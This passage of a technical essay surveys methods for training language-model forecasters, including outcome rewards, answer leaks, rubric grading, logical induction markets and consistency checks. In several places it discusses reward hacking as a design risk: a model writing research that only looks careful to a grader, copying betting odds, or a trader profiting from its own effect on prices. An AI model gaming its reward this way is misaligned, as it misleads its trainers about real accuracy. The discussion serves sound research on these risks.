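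In the 2025 study, the model also bet against Polymarket. It bought one share of whichever side was underpriced according to its forecast, at the market price plus one cent. It spent $433 and made a profit of $52, although its forecasts were less accurate than the market's. This can happen if the model's forecasts tend to be on the correct side of the market price. Suppose an event has a 60% chance, the market price is 0.50 and the model's forecast is 0.90. The expected Brier score is 0.33 for the model and 0.25 for the market, yet a share bought at 0.50 gains 0.10 on average. A trader in the training loop could therefore be useful even if it forecasts worse than the predictor.

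In both studies, the group chose the news that the model read. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, instead trained a 35-billion-parameter model to search for its own evidence on 2,113 Polymarket questions. They hid the market price because models that could see it scored between 0.186 and 0.215, close to the market's own 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. On 265 test questions without the price, the trained model scored 0.254 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, a gap too small to rank them. Always forecasting 0.5 would have beaten both, but the group had deliberately kept hard questions, those that the market priced between 0.10 and 0.90. The clearer gains from training were in calibration error, which fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and in the share of questions answered, which rose from 79% to nearly 100%.

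None of these groups trained a trader. They used only one part of the training loop, the predictor's loss on claims with known answers. Their results show that this part can work with noisy outcomes, at least when there are thousands of them. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL* suggests that about a thousand may be enough for a useful start. Its recipe makes two passes over 1,024 questions, with 32 forecasts per question, and most of the improvement comes in the first pass.

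### Training on questions as they resolve

Training on past questions works only if the trainer can keep later information from the predictor. Live questions avoid this problem because their answers do not exist yet. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the following cycle every day.

1. The system collects upcoming events from 72 websites and turns them into yes-or-no questions. A language model removes those that nobody could verify, that don't matter or that are unsafe to publish. About 2,050 candidates remain.
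2. The system keeps 500 of them, balancing the topics and avoiding near-duplicates.
3. At 20:00 the predictor makes four separate attempts at each question. In each attempt it searches the web at least once and then quotes a probability. The system stores the searches, the reasoning and the probability.
4. At 20:30 the next day, the system looks up the outcomes on the source websites.
5. Where it finds an outcome, it adds the reward −(p − y)² to the stored attempts. It discards the other questions, which made up about 36% of the total over five days of observation.
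6. The completed attempts update the predictor's weights.

Han and colleagues trained three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days. If the discard rate was typical, each model learned from about 2,600 settled questions. They then tested the original version and the eight daily versions of each model on the same 500 questions on the same day, so no version had easier questions or fresher news. Accuracy generally rose from one daily version to the next, while the Brier score and calibration error fell. On a separate daily test of at most 50 questions, including multiple-choice and numerical ones, the trained models also did better than the untrained ones and in some cases beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with web search.

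It is less clear what the models learned. Xu et al. (2026) warn in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that rewards based only on outcomes may encourage a model to quote base rates. For instance, the highest temperature usually falls outside any particular two-degree band, and a model can lower its Brier score considerably just by learning this. The gains on other kinds of question suggest the models learned more than base rates, but a comparison with a forecaster that quotes the base rate for each type of question would be more convincing.

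The models may also have learned to look up betting odds. Han and colleagues did not block prediction markets from the search results, which they list as a limitation. A predictor that copies Polymarket can have excellent prices on Polymarket's questions without being able to give useful prices on a conjecture that nobody is betting on.

### Leaked answers

Search engines do not reliably exclude information from after a cutoff date. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to dates before 2020. The results included an article on how the US Electoral College works, which is relevant to that search only because of the events of 6 January 2021. Another search returned a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Prize announced in October of that year.

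Leaks do more damage in training than in testing, because training rewards the model for finding them. Afifi and colleagues used three filters: a list of blocked websites, a check on dates, and a language model that judged each remaining result. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2026) gave some models access to past Wikipedia revisions, which have reliable dates.

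Even a faint leak can distort the scores. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model a leak as moving an honest forecast h a fraction w of the way towards the outcome y. The remaining error is (1 − w)(h − y), so the Brier score is (1 − w)² times the honest one. For example, an honest forecast of 0.4 for an event that happens scores 0.36. A leak that moves the forecast halfway, to 0.7, cuts the score to 0.09, which is three quarters of the improvement from knowing the answer. The gain is largest when the outcome is surprising, because the honest error is then large.

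A common test for leaks compares a model's scores on events before and after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends. Zhang and Stadie show that a gap in scores does not prove a leak. They scored five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model's training data is more informative about the period just after it ends than about later periods.

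Zhang and Stadie propose looking instead for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, since ordinary knowledge should fade gradually. Another option is to compare the model with one whose training data ended before any of the test questions resolved. If the second model's scores change over time in the same way, the cause is probably not a leak.

Training can also leak answers through the weights. If a model learns who won an election, it can infer who won the primary, so the question about the primary should come first in training. Turtel and colleagues (2025) prevent this leak by training on the questions in a single pass, in date order.

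### Questions that can settle only one way

A dataset of questions that had resolved by January 2024 included "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" The question could not resolve to "no" before 2036, so the answer had to be "yes". Similarly, a timeout cannot settle "this program halts" as false. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early, so their answers could be deduced without forecasting.

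The bias can also favour "no". In 2021 someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If that question appears in a set of questions that had all resolved by 2025, the answer must be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026.

If a training set includes questions that settled before their deadlines, and nearly all of them settled the same way, a predictor can learn to answer from the deadline alone. A trainer can check for this by looking at how the questions with future deadlines settled. The remedy is to use a question only after its deadline has passed, whichever way it settled. Turtel and colleagues applied this rule to the test questions in their 2025 study.

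Questions written after the event have a related fault. They can hint at the answer, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues found one that asked whether a body would be discovered in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street. Hardly anyone would ask this unless it had already happened. Even weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on the dataset that contained this question. *Future-as-Label* reduces the problem by writing its questions only from articles published before the event.

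### Ambiguous outcomes

Someone has to decide how each question resolved, and the question's wording may not settle it. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket has repeatedly resolved questions in mistaken or disputed ways. They also cite an error rate of 1 to 5% for an automated system that searched for answers. As with faulty Lean statements, such errors train the predictor to forecast the verdict rather than the event. A trainer can estimate the size of the problem by having two people or programs independently resolve the same sample of questions and counting how often they disagree.

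*Future-as-Label* discards doubtful cases, which gives cleaner labels but means the predictor learns mostly from events that were easy to verify.

### A preference for short waits

FutureWorld uses only questions that should resolve by the next day. This gives quick feedback, but the models practise on tomorrow's temperatures and match results rather than on events a year away. Training on past questions in date order has a milder form of the same problem. By the time the model reaches a question, it has already learned from events up to shortly before that question, so, as Paleka and colleagues point out, it learns to forecast only over short periods.

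A good average score can hide this weakness, so a trainer should report scores separately for each length of wait. The problem would probably be worse for conjectures, since those that settle fastest may have little in common with those that stay open for decades. FutureWorld also discards a question after one failed attempt to find the answer, even if the answer appears the next day. Han and colleagues say this wastes useful outcomes and that they have not yet found a better way to handle longer delays.

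### Rewarding luck

Each question has only one outcome, so a bad forecast can score well by luck. A model that assigns probability 1 to heads on a fair coin toss gets the highest possible reward half the time. Over many independent questions the luck averages out, and forecasting 0.5 gets a higher average reward.

Forecasting questions are often not independent. Suppose one election decides the answers to 100 questions, and either candidate is equally likely to win. A predictor that quotes 0.5 for every question is certain to get a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). A predictor that assumes one candidate will win scores either 0 or 1, for an average of 0.5. If a trainer tests several models on these questions and keeps the one with the best score, the trainer will probably keep one that guessed the right candidate. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods,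 because the same model is unlikely to guess correctly each time.

Xu et al. suggest that rewarding a model based on a single known outcome may train it to favour arguments that explain the result over arguments that the evidence supported at the time.

### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the outcome

Rewarding good reasoning directly is one way to avoid both waiting and luck. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, trained a 35-billion-parameter model with a rubric that doesn't use outcomes. The model divides its research into stages and writes a summary after each one. A second language model marks each stage on its searches, use of evidence, inference, choice of probability and summary. The marks give a reward between 0 and 1, but a serious fault such as an invented fact gives −1.

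On 126 Polymarket questions, the untrained model had a Brier score of 0.221. Giving it the system of stages and summaries improved the score to 0.193, training it on examples of their use improved it to 0.162, and training it with the rubric improved it to 0.147. The market scored 0.134. The rubric mattered more on 229 questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting test, where the model scored 0.198 untrained, 0.192 after training on the examples and 0.151 after training with the rubric.

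The rubric did not work in every setup. Without the stages, one training algorithm barely changed the ForecastBench score and made the model worse than the untrained one on the Polymarket questions. Another algorithm improved both scores.

Han and colleagues object that training on a rubric rewards something other than accurate forecasts, which are what the trainer wants. A model might learn to write research that merely looks careful to the grader. A rubric may also miss errors that show only across many forecasts. For example, events to which the model assigns a probability of 80% may happen only 60% of the time, even if each forecast comes with a reasonable argument.

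Chai and colleagues prove that rubric rewards can give the same average training signal as outcome rewards, with less noise. The proof assumes that the rubric's marks are calibrated, meaning roughly that they match the average reward that such reasoning would eventually receive. Testing that assumption requires outcomes.

Chai and colleagues examined 150 attempts at 30 live questions and found that attempts with flawed reasoning predicted the right outcome about as often as attempts without flaws. They conclude that outcomes are a poor guide to the quality of reasoning. But 30 questions are too few to tell whether they are right or whether the flaws matter little for accuracy. If the flaws matter little, a reward for avoiding them would do little to improve forecasts.

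A rubric also cannot settle a bet, since it does not determine whether a share pays 1 or 0. It could give the predictor extra feedback between settlements during training. The trader would still be paid according to real outcomes, which would also show whether the rubric was helping.

### Forecasting the date of a proof

Some forecasting questions are about mathematics, such as "Will there be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026?" This question settles like any other question about an event. Forecasters had been answering questions of this kind for years before the proof appeared in November 2026.

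| Date of forecast | Median date for a proof or other resolution |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2067 |
| November 2025 | December 2059 |
| July 2026 | 2040s |
| One week before the proof | 2035 |

All four forecasts come from Metaculus, though not all from the same question, and the one from November 2025 had only 21 forecasters. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reports the last two on his blog thezvi, notes that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date, so the median probably lagged behind what people believed. The mathematician Terence Tao was no closer about a month before the announcement, when he suggested that humans and AI might manage a proof by 2050, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

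The 2021 Metaculus essay *Riemann Hypothesis* shows one way to arrive at such dates. It assumes that effort on the problem had grown by 2% a year since 1859, so the total by 2021 equaled about 50 years of work at that year's level. Laplace's rule for events that have not happened yet then gives an average further wait of 50 years. If the chance of a proof is the same every year, the median wait is 50 × ln 2, or about 35 years, which gives 2056.

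The essay's second estimate uses the seven Millennium Prize problems, of which mathematicians had solved one in 21 years. Laplace's rule gives each problem a (1 + 1)/(21 × 7 + 2) = 2/149 chance of being solved each year, and a median date of 2073.

Both calculations assume that effort will stay close to the 2021 level. The forecasts may therefore have been wrong because AI greatly increased the available effort, even if forecasters judged the problem's difficulty quite well.

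If the chance of a proof is constant over time, a median of 2035 implies about a 0.9% chance of a proof in any 40-day period, including one in 2026. People are writing about this forecast because the unlikely event happened, and one miss cannot show that the forecasters' probabilities were bad in general. Mowshowitz also describes a forecast by Claude of only a 0.05% chance of a proof in a 40-day window, assuming a certain level of effort. The proof is stronger evidence against that forecast, but it is still a single outcome.

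The repeated revisions are more informative. If forecasters use evidence well, nobody should be able to predict the direction of their next revision. Here the median moved earlier each time, even though each year without a proof should by itself have moved it later. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026 also make bad luck a less likely explanation. However, AI progress is a common cause of these surprises, so they are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent misses.

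The same caution applies to correct bets. In December 2024 Matt Schwartz bet at even odds that a proof would appear by the end of 2026, and he won $200. His win doesn't show that 50% was the right probability at the time. After the proof, the market price for P versus NP being resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% within about a week. Mowshowitz calls this an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

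Wording matters for these questions too. isinlor (2020) asked on Metaculus, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and forecasters gave it a 38% chance in November 2025. But it isn't obvious which problem was solved next. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof. According to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, researchers are not yet as confident in that solution as in the Riemann proof. A related Metaculus question requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof meets neither condition, because Alpöge worked on it with Claude and no journal has published it.

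Forecasters did much better on whether the hypothesis was true. In late 2024 they gave 92% on Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, conditional on a proof or refutation by 2100. That forecast has a Brier score of 0.0064. A forecast of 0.01 for "a proof by the end of 2026" would score 0.98, though the same person could sensibly have made both. A predictor trained on proof dates would learn mostly about provers' progress and little about which conjectures are true.

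## What a bet is worth while its claim is open

Matt Schwartz's bet on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had a deadline two years away, but a share in the hypothesis itself had none. Someone who bought a share in 1900 would still be waiting for the money 126 years later. A trainer cannot wait that long, because the predictor and the trader both learn from the trader's profit. Each open bet therefore needs a value at the end of the round.

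### One open claim under six rules

Suppose the predictor quotes 0.40 for a claim X and the trader buys ten shares for 4 dollars. The proof budget runs out before X is proved or disproved. A month later, after someone has proved a special case of X, the predictor quotes 0.55. Another forecaster, which has had more time to work on X, gives it a probability of 0.70. The trader will make 6 dollars if X settles as true and lose 4 dollars if it settles as false. Until then, the trainer could use any of these rules to value the bet.

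| Rule for the open bet | Value of a share | Trader's profit | What the trader learns to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | none | 0 | ignore claims that stay open |
| Count it as lost | 0 | −4.00 | avoid claims that may stay open |
| Worst plausible world | 0 | −4.00 | the same, unless other bets offset the risk |
| Current price | 0.40 | 0 | nothing until the price moves |
| Later price | 0.55 | +1.50 | predict price changes |
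| Another forecaster's answer | 0.70 | +3.00 | predict that forecaster |

The choice of rule affects the predictor because the betting term in its loss moves its prices in the direction of the trader's bets. The trainer may also use the value of a share in place of the missing outcome in the Brier term, which pulls the price directly towards that value.

Dropping open bets adds no wrong labels, but it means the predictor learns only from claims that settle. It also discards information that is available before then. If the predictor quotes 0.8 for an open claim and 0.6 for its negation, at least one of the prices must be wrong, but the trader earns nothing for finding the error.

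Counting open bets as lost makes the trader too cautious. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of settling in time and, if it settles, a 60% chance of being true. A buyer then wins with probability 0.18, so buying is profitable on average only at prices below 0.18. A seller wins with probability 0.12, so selling is profitable on average only at prices above 0.88. The predictor could quote any price in between, and a well-informed trader would not bet. If 90% of such claims settled in time, the range would shrink to 0.54–0.64.

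Labeling every open claim 0 when training the predictor would be worse, because the predictor would learn that hard claims are false. It would learn the same thing from a share that expires at 0 when no proof appears by the deadline.

### How logical induction values a holding

Garrabrant and colleagues value all of a trader's bets together, once in each plausible world. A plausible world is an assignment of true and false that the sentences proved so far do not rule out. In the earlier example, a trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in total.

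| A | B | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | $0 | −$5 |
| true | false | $10 | +$5 |
| false | true | $10 | +$5 |
| true | true | $20 | +$15 |

At first all four rows are plausible, so the shares could be worth nothing. When the deductive process lists "A or B", the top row drops out and the trader's lowest net worth rises from −5 to +5 dollars, even if neither A nor B is ever proved. If the process later lists "A and B are not both true", the bottom row also drops out, and the shares are worth exactly 10 dollars in either remaining row. A trainer who counted each open bet as lost would still record a loss of 5 dollars.

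To exploit the market, a trader must keep its lowest plausible net worth above some fixed bound, but its gains need to grow without limit only in the most favourable plausible world. This matters for claims that nobody can ever prove or refute. Suppose the price of such a claim falls towards 0. A trader can buy one share at no more than 1/2, another at no more than 1/4, another at no more than 1/8 and so on, so it never spends more than 1 dollar in total. In worlds where the claim is false, its net worth never falls below −1 dollar. In worlds where the claim is true, its net worth grows without limit, and these worlds stay plausible because nobody can refute the claim. Garrabrant and colleagues use this trader to prove that a logical inductor's price for such a claim cannot go to 0.

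A training loop that rewards only guaranteed profit would record a loss for the same trader. The predictor could then quote 0 for every claim of this kind, and the betting term would not correct it. Rewarding profit in the best plausible world would also fail, because any share bought below 1 makes a profit in some world where its claim is true. Logical induction can use the best plausible world because it requires unlimited gains from a limited stake, which no finite training run can test for.

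### Selling before the claim settles

A trader can also make money on an open claim by selling its shares. If the price keeps swinging between 0.40 and 0.60, a trader that buys one share at 0.40 and sells it at 0.60 makes 20 cents per swing. It holds at most one share, which is worth at least 0 in every world, so it never risks more than 40 cents, while its total profit grows without limit as the swings continue. A market that satisfies the logical induction criterion must prevent this, so the price of every sentence converges, including sentences that never settle.

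The argument depends on the limit of one share. Suppose the trader instead buys 10 shares in the first swing, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. It makes 2, 20 and 200 dollars, but just before each sale its net worth in the worst world is −4, −38 and −378 dollars. It profits from every swing, yet its possible loss has no bound, so it does not exploit the market in the strict sense.

Resale forces the price to converge but does not determine the value it converges to. A predictor that always quotes 0.5 for X gives traders no price swings to profit from. Only settlements and bets on related claims can show that 0.5 is wrong.

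In general, no one can calculate in advance when a price will have converged. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no computable function gives, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price stays above a threshold such as 0.99. With such a function, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable by waiting until that day and checking the price, and no program can decide this. A trainer who sees a steady price therefore cannot tell whether it has reached its final value or is about to move.

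### Limiting what a trader can lose

To build their market, Garrabrant and colleagues pass every trader through a step that enforces a budget of b dollars. For each plausible world, this step compares what the day's trade would lose there with the money the trader has left there, which is b plus its net worth. It then multiplies the whole trade by

min over plausible worlds of 1 / max(1, loss ÷ money left)

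The trade in A and B would lose 5 dollars in the world where both are false. If the trader's budget is 4 dollars, the construction scales the trade by 4/5, so the trader buys eight shares of each instead of ten. It then bars this version of the trader from all later trading, because the original trade would have overspent its budget. With a budget of 6 dollars, the factor is 1 and the trader makes the whole trade.

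The market includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget, so if a trader's possible losses are bounded, some copy has a large enough budget to trade without interference. A combined trader adds up the trades of all the copies, giving the copy of trader number k with budget b the weight 2^(−k−b). With these weights, it can never lose more than 2 dollars in any plausible world. If one copy could gain without limit, so could the combined trader. The market prevents this by choosing prices on day n at which the combined trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars in any world, which keeps its total gain over all time below 1 dollar.

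Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the construction more briefly, with a rule that rejects any over-budget trade. This rule is simpler to program, but a tiny change in price can make a large trade vanish, and the search for prices relies on trades that change continuously with the price.

### What is hard to copy in training

The budget step requires finding the worst plausible world, and the number of possible worlds grows exponentially with the number of claims. Twenty claims have about a million assignments of true and false, and 50 have about a quadrillion. A good solver can often find the worst world without listing them all, but the general problem is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

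Splitting the claims into unrelated groups greatly reduces the number of assignments the trainer has to check. If 100 claims form 20 groups of five and no proved sentence connects the groups, the worst total is the sum of the worst values in each group. The trainer then checks 20 × 32 = 640 assignments instead of 2¹⁰⁰. In larger groups, the trainer can ignore some of the proved sentences. This leaves extra worlds in the calculation, which can only lower the worst value, so the trainer may overestimate the trader's possible loss but won't underestimate it. Checking a random sample of worlds can underestimate the loss, because the sample may miss the world in which the trader is ruined.

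Strict budgets also tie up a trader's money until its bets settle. Suppose a trader with 10 dollars knows that 90% of the claims of a certain kind are true, while the predictor prices them at 0.50. The trader spends all its money on 20 shares. If the claims settle by the next round, it gets back about 18 dollars and can bet more. If they take 1,000 rounds to settle, it can't bet again until then, even though the predictor still misprices new claims.

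Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs allow for such waits. In their argument about pseudorandom claims, the trader never holds more than one share's worth of open bets, and it counts a bet as open until the trader has had time to confirm the settlement. Since the market runs forever and these claims all settle eventually, the trader can always bet again. But a training run might end after the trader has made only a few bets.

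In an ordinary market, a trader's money also determines its influence. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found that when traders bet to maximize the long-run growth of their money, the market price is the average of their probabilities, weighted by wealth. If one trader has 10 dollars and gives a claim probability 0.9, while the others together have 90 dollars and give it 0.3, the price is 0.36. If 8 of the first trader's 10 dollars are stuck in open bets and only free money counts, the price drops to about 0.31. A market with many claims that settle slowly would therefore give more weight to traders who specialise in quick ones.

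Proofs of logical relations between claims can release some of the money tied up in open bets. After a trader with a budget of 6 dollars buys the shares of A and B, it has 1 dollar left in the worst world. When a proof of "A or B" appears, this rises to 11 dollars, and the trader can bet again before either claim settles.

The training loop described earlier avoids locked money by giving the trader a new budget every round. But the trader's total possible loss then grows with the number of rounds, and the trainer must make sure that the trader's record eventually includes all of its losses. Otherwise the trader can profit from bad bets. Suppose a trader with 5 dollars sells 100 shares at 0.10 in a claim that is true with probability 0.20. Its position looks harmless at the current price, since it received 10 dollars for shares worth 10 dollars. The trader keeps the 10 dollars if the claim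 is false, but if the claim is true, it owes 100 dollars and has only 15.

The trader loses 10 dollars on average if its full debt counts (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90). If its loss is capped at its own 5 dollars, it gains 7 dollars on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5). Training would then reward it for selling a claim that was already priced too low, and the betting term would push the price down further.

### Later prices as training targets

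If the trainer values the ten shares of X at the later price of 0.55, the trader makes 1.50 dollars within a month. If X eventually settles as true, the trader receives another 4.50, for a total gain of 6 dollars. If it settles as false, the trader gives back 5.50, for a total loss of 4 dollars. These totals don't depend on the prices in between, so if a claim settles, this rule affects only the timing of the trader's feedback. If a claim never settles, the trader's only feedback comes from intermediate prices.

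The predictor can learn from later prices too. Reinforcement learning has a standard method for this, temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction towards the next one instead of waiting for the final result. With a learning rate of α, the update is

new pₜ = pₜ + α(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)

For X and α = 0.1, the original estimate moves from 0.40 to 0.415. In a neural network, the update changes the weights, so the prices of similar claims move too. When a claim settles, the outcome replaces pₜ₊₁. The trainer should treat the later price as fixed during the update, or the network may reduce the difference between the two prices by making the later one worse.

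A later price can be a better label than the outcome because it varies less by chance. Suppose the right price today is 0.40 and next month's evidence will move it to 0.70 or 0.10 with equal probability. The later price and the outcome both average 0.40, but the price has a variance of 0.09 and the outcome has a variance of 0.24. Estimating that average to the same precision therefore takes about 2.7 times as many outcomes as later prices, and the prices arrive sooner.

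Logical inductors have the property that this method trains for. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the price of the nth claim on day n gets ever closer to the market's expectation, on that day, of the claim's price at a chosen later date. If the market's expectation of next month's price is 0.55, today's price should be about 0.55. But a predictor can have this property without having good prices. For example, a predictor that always quotes 0.5 makes no temporal-difference error on any claim that stays open.

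Later prices help only if they add outside information, such as a proved special case, a longer search or the settlement of a related claim. If the later price is wrong, the method copies the error back to the earlier one. The method seems most useful for claims with a long chain of partial results, and least useful for problems such as repeated squaring, where no evidence arrives until the computation finishes.

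During training, the trader may also profit from its own effect on the price. Suppose it buys X at 0.40, and the betting term then moves the predictor's price to 0.43. At the new price, each share shows a profit of 3 cents, although nobody has learned anything about X. The trader would learn to buy the claims whose prices rise most in response to its own bets. To avoid this, the trainer could take the later price from a separate copy of the predictor that has not trained on this trader's bets but has had more time or newer evidence.

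### Paying on another forecaster's answer

The trainer can ask a better-informed forecaster how likely X is, rather than wait for the predictor's price to change. If the forecaster says 0.70, the trainer pays 0.70 per share. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) shows when such payments encourage honest forecasts.

In their market, forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier probabilities and quote a new one. After each quote, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecaster's probability r then takes the place of the outcome. A forecaster who moved the market from p to q receives

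r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

A forecaster who moved the market from 0.40 to 0.55 gains about 0.14 if r is 0.70 and loses about 0.05 if r is 0.40. The last k forecasters get a flat fee, because too few others quote after them for the final answer to be a fair test of their forecasts.

That gap of k forecasters is meant to prevent manipulation. If the reference forecaster sees a quote and believes it, an exaggerated quote can make the reference more confident, and agreement on a confident probability earns more than agreement on an uncertain one. Hiding the quotes instead rewards forecasters for shading their answers towards what everyone believed at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both incentives shrink as the reference gains access to more independent evidence. With enough evidence, each forecaster does best by reporting honestly, provided that the others do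 too.

The formula also gives the number of forecasters required. If each has a private clue that points the right way 72% of the time, 38 later clues are enough to keep one forecaster's report from shifting the expected final answer more than 0.01 from that forecaster's honest probability. If the clues are right only 55% of the time, 461 are needed.

The proof assumes that the forecasters reason perfectly, start with the same beliefs and have evidence that is independent given whether the claim is true. Language models are unlikely to meet the last condition. Forty copies of one model were trained on the same papers and tend to make the same mistakes, so consulting all forty may add little to consulting one.

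The market can reward forecasters for a mistake they share. Suppose a false claim is priced at 0.40, and a flawed argument convinces both the predictor and the reference that 0.80 is right. While the claim is open, the predictor receives about +0.33 for moving the price to 0.80. If the claim had settled, the same move would have earned −1.10. Training on such rewards would make the predictor more confident in the flawed argument, and if the reference also learns from the predictor, training would not push either to change its answer.

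The payment formula gives some protection against forecasters agreeing without effort. If they all repeat the starting price, nobody improves on anyone else's quote and everyone receives 0. But they could all swap the meanings of "true" and "false" and still be in equilibrium. Srinivasan and colleagues consider this implausible, and a few settled claims should expose it.

Forecasters could be paid before the market closes if each one's reference were whoever quotes k places later. The trainer's total payout would then have no limit. Suppose the price keeps moving back and forth between 0.40 and 0.60, and each move happens to have a reference that agrees with it. Every move earns about 0.08, although the price never gets anywhere. Using one final reference for everyone is safer for the trainer because the gains and losses from these moves cancel, but it brings back some of the delay.

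The evidence that self-resolving markets work is thin. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) argues that a market which pays according to its own prices is a bubble without fundamental value. It also describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate, whose forecasts were right for 75% of the outcomes. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid the traders according to the final prices. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so this did not test a self-resolving market. Srinivasan and colleagues themselves call experiments the most important next step and describe the results for related payment schemes as mixed.

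A trainer can at least test a reference before relying on it, by collecting its answers on open claims and computing its Brier score on the claims that later settle. A good score would justify using the reference for similar claims. It would be much weaker evidence about claims that stay open for decades, because whatever makes them hard to prove may also make the reference's answers less accurate.

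## Training on logical consistency when few claims settle

When the predictor's prices for related claims conflict, some set of bets makes a profit however the claims turn out. A trainer can therefore also pay the trader for those bets without a reference forecaster or any settlement. Most hard conjectures will probably stay open throughout a training run, so these may be the only reliable payments a trainer can make on them.

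### The profit from a claim and its negation

Suppose the predictor quotes p for a claim and r for its negation. Exactly one of them is true, so half a share of each always pays 0.50 in total. If p + r is more than 1, the trader sells half a share of each, receives (p + r)/2 and pays out 0.50. If p + r is less than 1, it buys them instead. Its guaranteed profit is

g = |p + r − 1| / 2

For the earlier prices of 0.8 and 0.6, g is 0.20.

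No other way of dividing one share between the two claims guarantees a larger profit. The nearest consistent prices, 0.6 and 0.4, are each 0.20 away from the quoted ones. If 0.6 and 0.4 were the real probabilities, a trader with one share to bet would gain at most 0.20 on average. The guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst outcome, which can't exceed the average, so it is at most 0.20.

The same reasoning covers larger sets of claims. The largest profit a trader can guarantee is the smallest d for which moving each price by at most d can make the whole set consistent. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the bets that guarantee this profit. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) points out that a theorem of Bruno de Finetti implies the profit is zero exactly when some probability distribution fits all the prices. A predictor whose prices allow no guaranteed profit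 would therefore pass every other consistency test on those prices.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example with three claims. A language model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock's return would be in one range, 0.3833 that it would be in the next range up, and 0.8167 that it would be in either. The first two probabilities should add up to the third but are 0.0334 short. With these probabilities as prices, a trader that buys a third of a share in each narrow range and sells a third of a share in the wide one is certain to make 0.0111.

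The trainer has to know how the claims are related, but not which of them are true. Some relations are clear from the wording, such as those between a claim and its negation, or between "A and B" and each of its parts. A prover can find others. If it proves that A implies B, a trader can profit whenever the price of A is higher than the price of B, even if neither claim is ever settled.

### Prices that move as the trader buys

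These calculations limit the trader to one share because, at fixed prices, it could otherwise increase its profit indefinitely by trading more shares. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a logarithmic market maker, whose price moves with each purchase. A trader that moves the price of a claim from p to q earns log(q/p) if the claim is true and log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it is false.

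With a claim at p and its negation at r, the trader moves the prices to a consistent pair, q and 1 − q. Its total profit is

- log(q/p) + log(q/(1 − r)) if the claim is true
- log((1 − q)/(1 − p)) + log((1 − q)/r) if the claim is false

Raising q increases the first profit and reduces the second, so the worst case is best when the two are equal. Solving for q gives a guaranteed profit of

V = −2 log( √(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r) )

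At p = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the trader moves the prices to about 0.45 and 0.55, and V is about 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count a set of forecasts as failing a check if V is at least 0.01.

The two measures rank conflicts differently. The prices 0.89 and 0.01 also miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so g is 0.05 for both pairs. But V is about 0.057 for the second pair, more than five times its value for the first, because the logarithm penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily. V also shrinks much faster than g as prices approach consistency. At 0.5 and 0.51, V is only 0.0001, while g is 0.005. Used as a loss, V would hardly affect the predictor when conflicts are small. Dragonevskiy trained with g, which pushes as hard on a small conflict as on a large one.

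### Consistency and accuracy

Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to forecasts from eight language models, some of which also reasoned in writing before answering. The simpler checks cover negations, paraphrases, implications and combinations with "and" or "or". Others involve conditional probabilities, such as checking that the probability of A times the probability of B given A equals the probability of "A and B". The questions came from forecasting websites and news articles, and their outcomes were known, so Paleka and colleagues could compare each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score.

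More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. Averaged over all ten checks, V had a correlation of 0.62 with the Brier score on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. Lower is better for both V and the Brier score. The conditional check above had the highest correlation on the website questions, at 0.92. On the news questions its correlation was 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for a three-event version of the same check. The negation check had much lower correlations, 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the forecasters with fewer negation conflicts were, if anything, less accurate.

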